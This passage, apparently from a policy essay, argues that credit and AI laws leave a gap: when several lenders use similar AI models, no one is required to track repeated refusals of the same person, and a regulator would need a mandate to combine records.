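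None of these credit, AI or platform laws requires anyone to count how many organisations have turned down the same person. A lender is responsible for its own policy, and a developer for its own system. The developer of a widely used model is better placed than a lender to notice a problem, because it may see results from many customers, and the AI Act will require it to monitor those results. But if five lenders use five developers' models, all trained on similar data, each developer will see only its own share of the refusals. A regulator could use the cryptographic methods described earlier to combine the records, but lawmakers would first have to give it that job.
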